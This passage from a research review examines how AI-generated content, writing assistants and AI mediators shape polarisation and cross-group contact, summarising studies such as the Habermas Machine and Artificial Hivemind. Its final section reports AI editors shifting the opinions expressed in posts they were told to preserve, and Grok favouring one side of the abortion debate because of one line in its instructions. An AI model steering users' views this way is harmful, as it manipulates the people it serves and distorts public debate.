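Coordination can also reveal a campaign. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combined a message detector's results across users, topics and periods instead of judging each message alone. The method found campaigns that Grimme had planted in real data, and it indicated rising coordinated activity around the 2024 American election.

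### Attention, distrust and bans

Everyone can produce content easily, but people have no more time to read it. If the number of posts rises tenfold and people read as much as before, the average post reaches a tenth as many readers. Complex contagion is reduced more, because it requires people to notice several contacts. If someone has a 50% chance of seeing any given contact's post, the chance of seeing both of two such posts is 25%. If the chance of seeing each post falls to 5%, the chance of seeing both falls to 0.25%, a hundredfold drop. Schroeder and colleagues expect that users and ranking algorithms may respond to a flood of AI posts by relying more on follower counts, verification and fame. That would favour established accounts over newly invented ones.

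Many people also distrust AI content when they recognise it. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. They also cite a study in which AI labels reduced engagement on TikTok. This distrust offers little protection when people cannot tell that AI produced the content. In research cited by He and colleagues, people identified AI text correctly only 50 to 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

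Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 40 popular platforms and found that just over two thirds had explicit policies on AI content. Most of these policies dealt with labelling or with AI content that broke other rules. Individual communities can be stricter. r/RealOrAI, where members judge together whether images and videos are genuine, forbids AI-written comments, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026).

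A ban stops people who follow rules, but moderators have to detect AI content posted by everyone else. If only some communities enforce bans, AI content is likely to collect in the others. A campaign that tried to seed every group equally would then place more content in the lenient communities, and cross-group ties would matter again for reaching the stricter ones.

### Similar text without any contact

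Two groups can end up with similar text even if nothing passes between them. If people in both groups use the same few AI models to write posts, answer questions or suggest ideas, a situation called model monoculture, the models' recurring patterns will appear in both groups' text.

The best-known evidence, though contested, is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

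Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, while the other comparisons used many different images, such as pickpockets and glaciers. They agree that the answers are concentrated but dispute that they form two clusters. The concentration was even higher in a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues gave them. At the 80.5% rate, if two people each asked a randomly chosen model from the 15, both would get a river about 65% of the time.

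Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Their more serious objection is to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so a computer can rate them as similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original test for high similarity. Pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither study collected answers from people, who may also mention rivers when asked about time, so it is unknown whether AI models are more alike than the people who use them.

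Model monoculture can resemble bridging because both make groups more alike. The averaging model shows the difference. Suppose people in both groups give weight w to the view of one AI model, c, and the rest to their contacts. Then

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)[(1 − μ)aₜ + μbₜ] + wc,

and the equation for b is the same with a and b exchanged. Each round multiplies the gap between the groups by (1 − w)(1 − 2μ), so the gap closes even when μ is zero. With w = 0.05 and no cross-group ties, it closes as fast as it would with μ = 0.025 and no AI model.

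Cross-group ties and a shared AI model can both bring two groups to agreement, but on different opinions. If A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.4, cross-group ties bring both to 0.3. An AI model with a fixed view of 0.9 brings both to 0.9, which is further from either group's starting point than the groups were from each other. In the AI case, neither group learns from the other, and if the model is wrong, both make the same mistake. This assumes that the model gives everyone the same view. A model that adapted its answers to each group's opinions could keep those opinions apart.

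Researchers who find the same phrases in two communities therefore cannot conclude that ties connect them. Monoculture may also remove the variety that separation would otherwise preserve. Two separate groups that each choose at random between two approaches to a problem will choose different ones half of the time, but only 18% of the time if each follows a model that recommends one approach 90% of the time. The groups would then usually have nothing new to combine if they later came into contact.

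## AI systems as go-betweens in conversation

AI systems can change what people communicate to each other by suggesting how to phrase a message or by writing a statement on behalf of a divided group. They can also join a network as members that post and reply, which makes them contacts themselves.

### Help with phrasing a message

In most experiments on cross-group contact, researchers decide who meets whom. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) let people choose, and tested whether AI help with wording affected who ended up talking to whom. They studied 711 American participants in 80 online sessions of 6 to 15 people. In each session, participants discussed the issue, such as immigration or gun control, on which their opinions were most evenly spread. They chatted by text in groups of three or four, over four three-minute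 rounds. After each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one.

In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a new message whenever someone in the group posted, and participants could send, edit or ignore it. One version, the individual assistant, received only the user's opinion, with instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". Another, the relational assistant, also received the opinions of the others in the group, with instructions to acknowledge their points, find common ground and sound cooperative. In other sessions, participants saw only a line of on-screen advice to do these things themselves.

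The main outcome was assortativity, here the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group.

| Type of help | Assortativity, compared with no help | Tone of messages, compared with no help (scale from −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual suggestions | No significant difference | +0.048 |
| Relational suggestions | Lower by a further 0.056 each round | +0.136 |
| Written advice | No detectable effect | +0.036 |

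With relational suggestions, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the session. In the two-group model, where assortativity is 1 − 2μ, this would mean that the mixing share μ rose by almost 0.07, for example from 0.25 to 0.32.

Individual suggestions left assortativity about the same, but the distance between the groups' opinions grew by about 0.29 a round, compared with 0.11 without help. Both results can hold because assortativity is calculated from pairs of people, and a small breakaway group contains few pairs. That group may still have as much weight as a large one in the average distance between groups.

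### Friendlier talk, same opinions

The groups became more mixed because of who stayed with whom, not because people changed their minds. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stated opinion. About a third left their group after each round, and AI help did not significantly change that share.

Without help, people wrote less friendly messages as the opinions around them grew more distant from their own, but this hardly happened with relational suggestions. Groups that exchanged many friendly messages then tended to be more mixed in the next round. A quarter of the people who were offered relational suggestions never used one, but those who relied on them most also sent the most messages, so a minority could set the tone. People also wrote more positively in the messages they composed themselves.

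The link from friendly talk to mixed groups is the least certain part of this explanation. Huq and colleagues did not assign friendliness at random, and the estimate is only just significant (p = 0.043). Softened messages may also have hidden how much people disagreed, so some may have stayed because they did not notice the disagreement. Huq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI rewordings that stressed politeness and acknowledgement improved people's ratings of political conversations without shifting their policy views.

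These participants could leave a group easily because they were anonymous, paid strangers in a half-hour study. Colleagues and relatives can't regroup so easily. The individual assistant also had an unusually divisive instruction, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary writing assistants. The comparison with written advice is weaker than the others because Huq and colleagues ran the written-advice sessions in May 2026, nine months after the main experiment, so people were not randomly assigned between the two. Even if the difference is real, it is unclear whether the suggestions worked by saving effort, by giving people better words or by reminding them at the right moment.

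### A statement for a divided group

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator designed to write statements a whole group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

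Each person first writes a short opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then uses these predictions to run a simulated election. Members rank the leading statements themselves and privately criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement over the original between 64% and 68% of the time.

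Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by training one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offering a bonus for winning statements. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The result doesn't show that AI outperforms professional mediators, since the study didn't use any.

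Agreement within groups also rose by about eight points, measured by Tessler and colleagues as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. In a group of five, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger raises this figure by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

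When 75 other groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not change. Averaging models predict that such exposure brings people closer, but the agreement measure would miss anyone whose opinion moved without changing sides. The rise in agreement with a mediator may come from mediation in general rather than from AI, because agreement rose similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

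A mediator could please most members of a group by ignoring the rest. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by placing opinions and statements on a common scale from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20% to 26%.

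### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the aim of these systems rather than their results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a system built to maximise it may work against the free exchange he intended. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group can endorse a statement that sets out its disagreements fairly, and that its members may still hold different views afterwards.

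Another objection is that participants communicate only through the mediator, so the procedure creates no cross-group ties that could outlast it. By contrast, some of the mixed football teams in Iraq were still training together six months later. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that their method may miss the chance to build relationships. They also measured opinions immediately after the discussions, when the effects of treatments against partisan hostility tend to appear strongest.

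The system's main promise is scale, which the experiments did not test. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up by Tessler and others, warns that seeking wide endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. People would also struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody held. The proposed remedy is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, write a statement for each table and combine the statements in stages, so that people can inspect every step. Although AI saves the mediator's time, *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

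### Networks that mix people and AI

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents in the same network. They arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid and gave each a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position saw the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely accept and rewrote it to fit the group's views. The participants were all people, all copies of the AI model Grok, or half of each.

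Polarisation here is the variance of the statements, coded as −1 (against), 0 (neutral) or 1 (for). It started close to 1 in every network.

| Network | Final polarisation | Correlation between neighbours' opinions | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1 |
| AI only | 0.36 | 0.33 | 21 |
| Half and half | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1 |

Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI agents may act as bridges between opposing views, but they call the results preliminary. For the runs with only AI, the uncertainty they report for the average implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between single runs. If networks with people vary as much, a difference of 0.25 between two runs could easily arise by chance.

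Polarisation in the mixed network also fell partly because no statements against the claim survived. Participants were asked to guess what a group would accept, not to give their own opinion. When Gaubert and colleagues asked Grok for its own opinion instead, final polarisation in AI-only networks averaged 0.57, so changing the instruction had nearly as large an effect as mixing people and AI appeared to have.

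### Do AI agents seek out similar agents?

On the social network AI-Gram, every account that posts, comments or follows is an AI agent with an assigned personality and artistic style. In *AI-Gram*, Shin (2026) studied 1,007 of these agents and found that images from agents who had interacted were about 20% more similar than images from agents who had not.

This looks like homophily, but similarity hardly helped to predict ties once Shin controlled for how many ties each agent had and how many neighbours two agents shared. That does not rule out a preference for similar agents. If such a preference had already drawn similar agents together, they would share neighbours because of it, and controlling for shared neighbours would remove part of the effect Shin meant to isolate.

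The agents' styles did not converge either. Over time, an agent's images moved no closer to those of its contacts than to those of random agents. Shin attributes this to the design, in which every prompt starts with a fixed description of the agent's personality and the agent has little memory of earlier contact. Other AI-only networks have behaved differently. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users formed like-minded groups, and the agents in He and colleagues' simulated campaign changed their opinions. How AI agents sort themselves may therefore depend mostly on what their designers tell them and let them remember.

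### Arguing with an AI opponent

People who avoid political arguments with opponents may be willing to have them with a chatbot. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 American Democrats and Republicans for *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot for a median of 16 minutes, and 58 wrote an essay alone. In the chatbot arguments, some participants had to defend their own opinion against the AI, while others had to argue against their own opinion as the AI defended it.

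The study measured the gap between people's ratings of those who agreed with them on the issue and those who disagreed. Among people who defended their own side, the gap shrank by 0.27 standard deviations after a cooperative discussion and 0.34 after an adversarial debate. This reduction was about 0.21 standard deviations larger than among people who attacked their own side, although classroom research had suggested that playing devil's advocate would work better.

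People who defended their own side also moved towards the AI's position on the issue, whatever the AI's tone. This is hard to reconcile with Flache and Macy's repulsion rule, though a chatbot may provoke less resistance than a member of the rival party.

The evidence that the AI itself made the difference is weaker. Defending one's own side against it narrowed the gap more than writing an essay for that side, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.058) and few people wrote essays. The essay writers also had nobody to argue with, so the benefit might come from any dialogue.

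Two weeks later, 350 participants returned to argue about a new issue, and the reduction in hostility had disappeared. They were now rating a different set of opponents, so the result shows that goodwill did not carry over to other disagreements, but feelings about the original opponents may have stayed warmer. Those who had argued against their own opinion did score slightly higher on a measure of perspective-taking when they returned. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for later work, since they had not planned the analysis and a third of the participants had dropped out.

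### Do people who use the same assistant sound alike?

AI assistance can make writers seem more alike without bringing their opinions closer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. One of three AI models then wrote a version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which.

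The AI versions seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures. Writers came across as friendlier, less angry and more confident. Those who had seemed least confident gained the most, which narrowed the differences between writers. But writers' political opinions also seemed more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Two opponents who use the same assistant might therefore seem to disagree more, even as their tone becomes more similar. Since people already overestimate how extreme the other side is, seeming more extreme could cancel some of the benefit of a friendlier tone.

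Writers did little to prevent these distortions. They edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, even though most said they would not want to seem more extreme. In follow-up studies, warning writers about the distortions did not reliably change what they did, and telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not help. The distortion was about half as large when the AI worked from a full paragraph rather than only a rating of agreement, so people who write first and then ask for improvements keep more of their own voice.

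Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across but not whether their views changed. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, people's tone changed without a change in their opinions, so similar wording is poor evidence of similar views. The worry about model monoculture is more serious when people take ideas or facts from the AI as well as phrasing.

### Influence over both sides

If people on both sides use the same mediator, whoever designs it could influence both sides. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models from five families to improve human posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The edits still tended to shift the opinions expressed in the posts, mostly in similar directions across models, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

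Tsirtsis and colleagues then added such an editor to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In its simplest form, an opinion x reaches other people as

mx + (1 − m)ν,

where ν is the position towards which the AI pulls and 1 − m is the strength of the pull. If everyone gives weight s to their first opinion and influence between people is mutual, the population's average opinion eventually shifts by

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

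times the average tilt from editing everyone's first opinion once. With s = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the final shift is almost three times the initial tilt, because people absorb tilted opinions and the AI then tilts them again when they pass them on.

The table applies this to two equal groups with a mixing share of 0.05 and an AI that pulls towards 0.7.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opinions | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
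| Final opinions without AI | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Final opinions with AI editing | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The AI narrows the gap, but it also leaves both groups closer to its own position than they would otherwise be. A platform that tracked only polarisation would count this as a success. The formula assumes that edits pull everyone towards one point. If the edits make both sides sound more extreme, as Röttger and colleagues found, the gap could widen instead.

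In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of users let an AI edit every post and never rejected an edit. The final shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the initial tilt. Nobody has measured such a shift in a real population.

There is better evidence that a company can control which side its AI system favors. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post, and applied it to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok backed the posts opposing abortion rights more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed one line calling for "challenging mainstream narratives" from X's instructions, the difference was no longer significant. The test covered one subject and few posts, and it did not measure whether readers changed their minds.

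Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in a citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On some questions, opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. They found no significant link between which way the AI's statements leaned and which way groups moved (p = 0.15), but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so a modest influence remains possible.

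An AI mediator may have less influence over people who suspect it of bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, an AI was less able to talk people out of misconceptions if they had been told it was biased against their party. This doesn't protect people who are unaware of the bias, and a small bias in an edited post is hard to see. Using mediators from several companies would reduce the influence of any one of them, but it would do less to counter biases that their models share.
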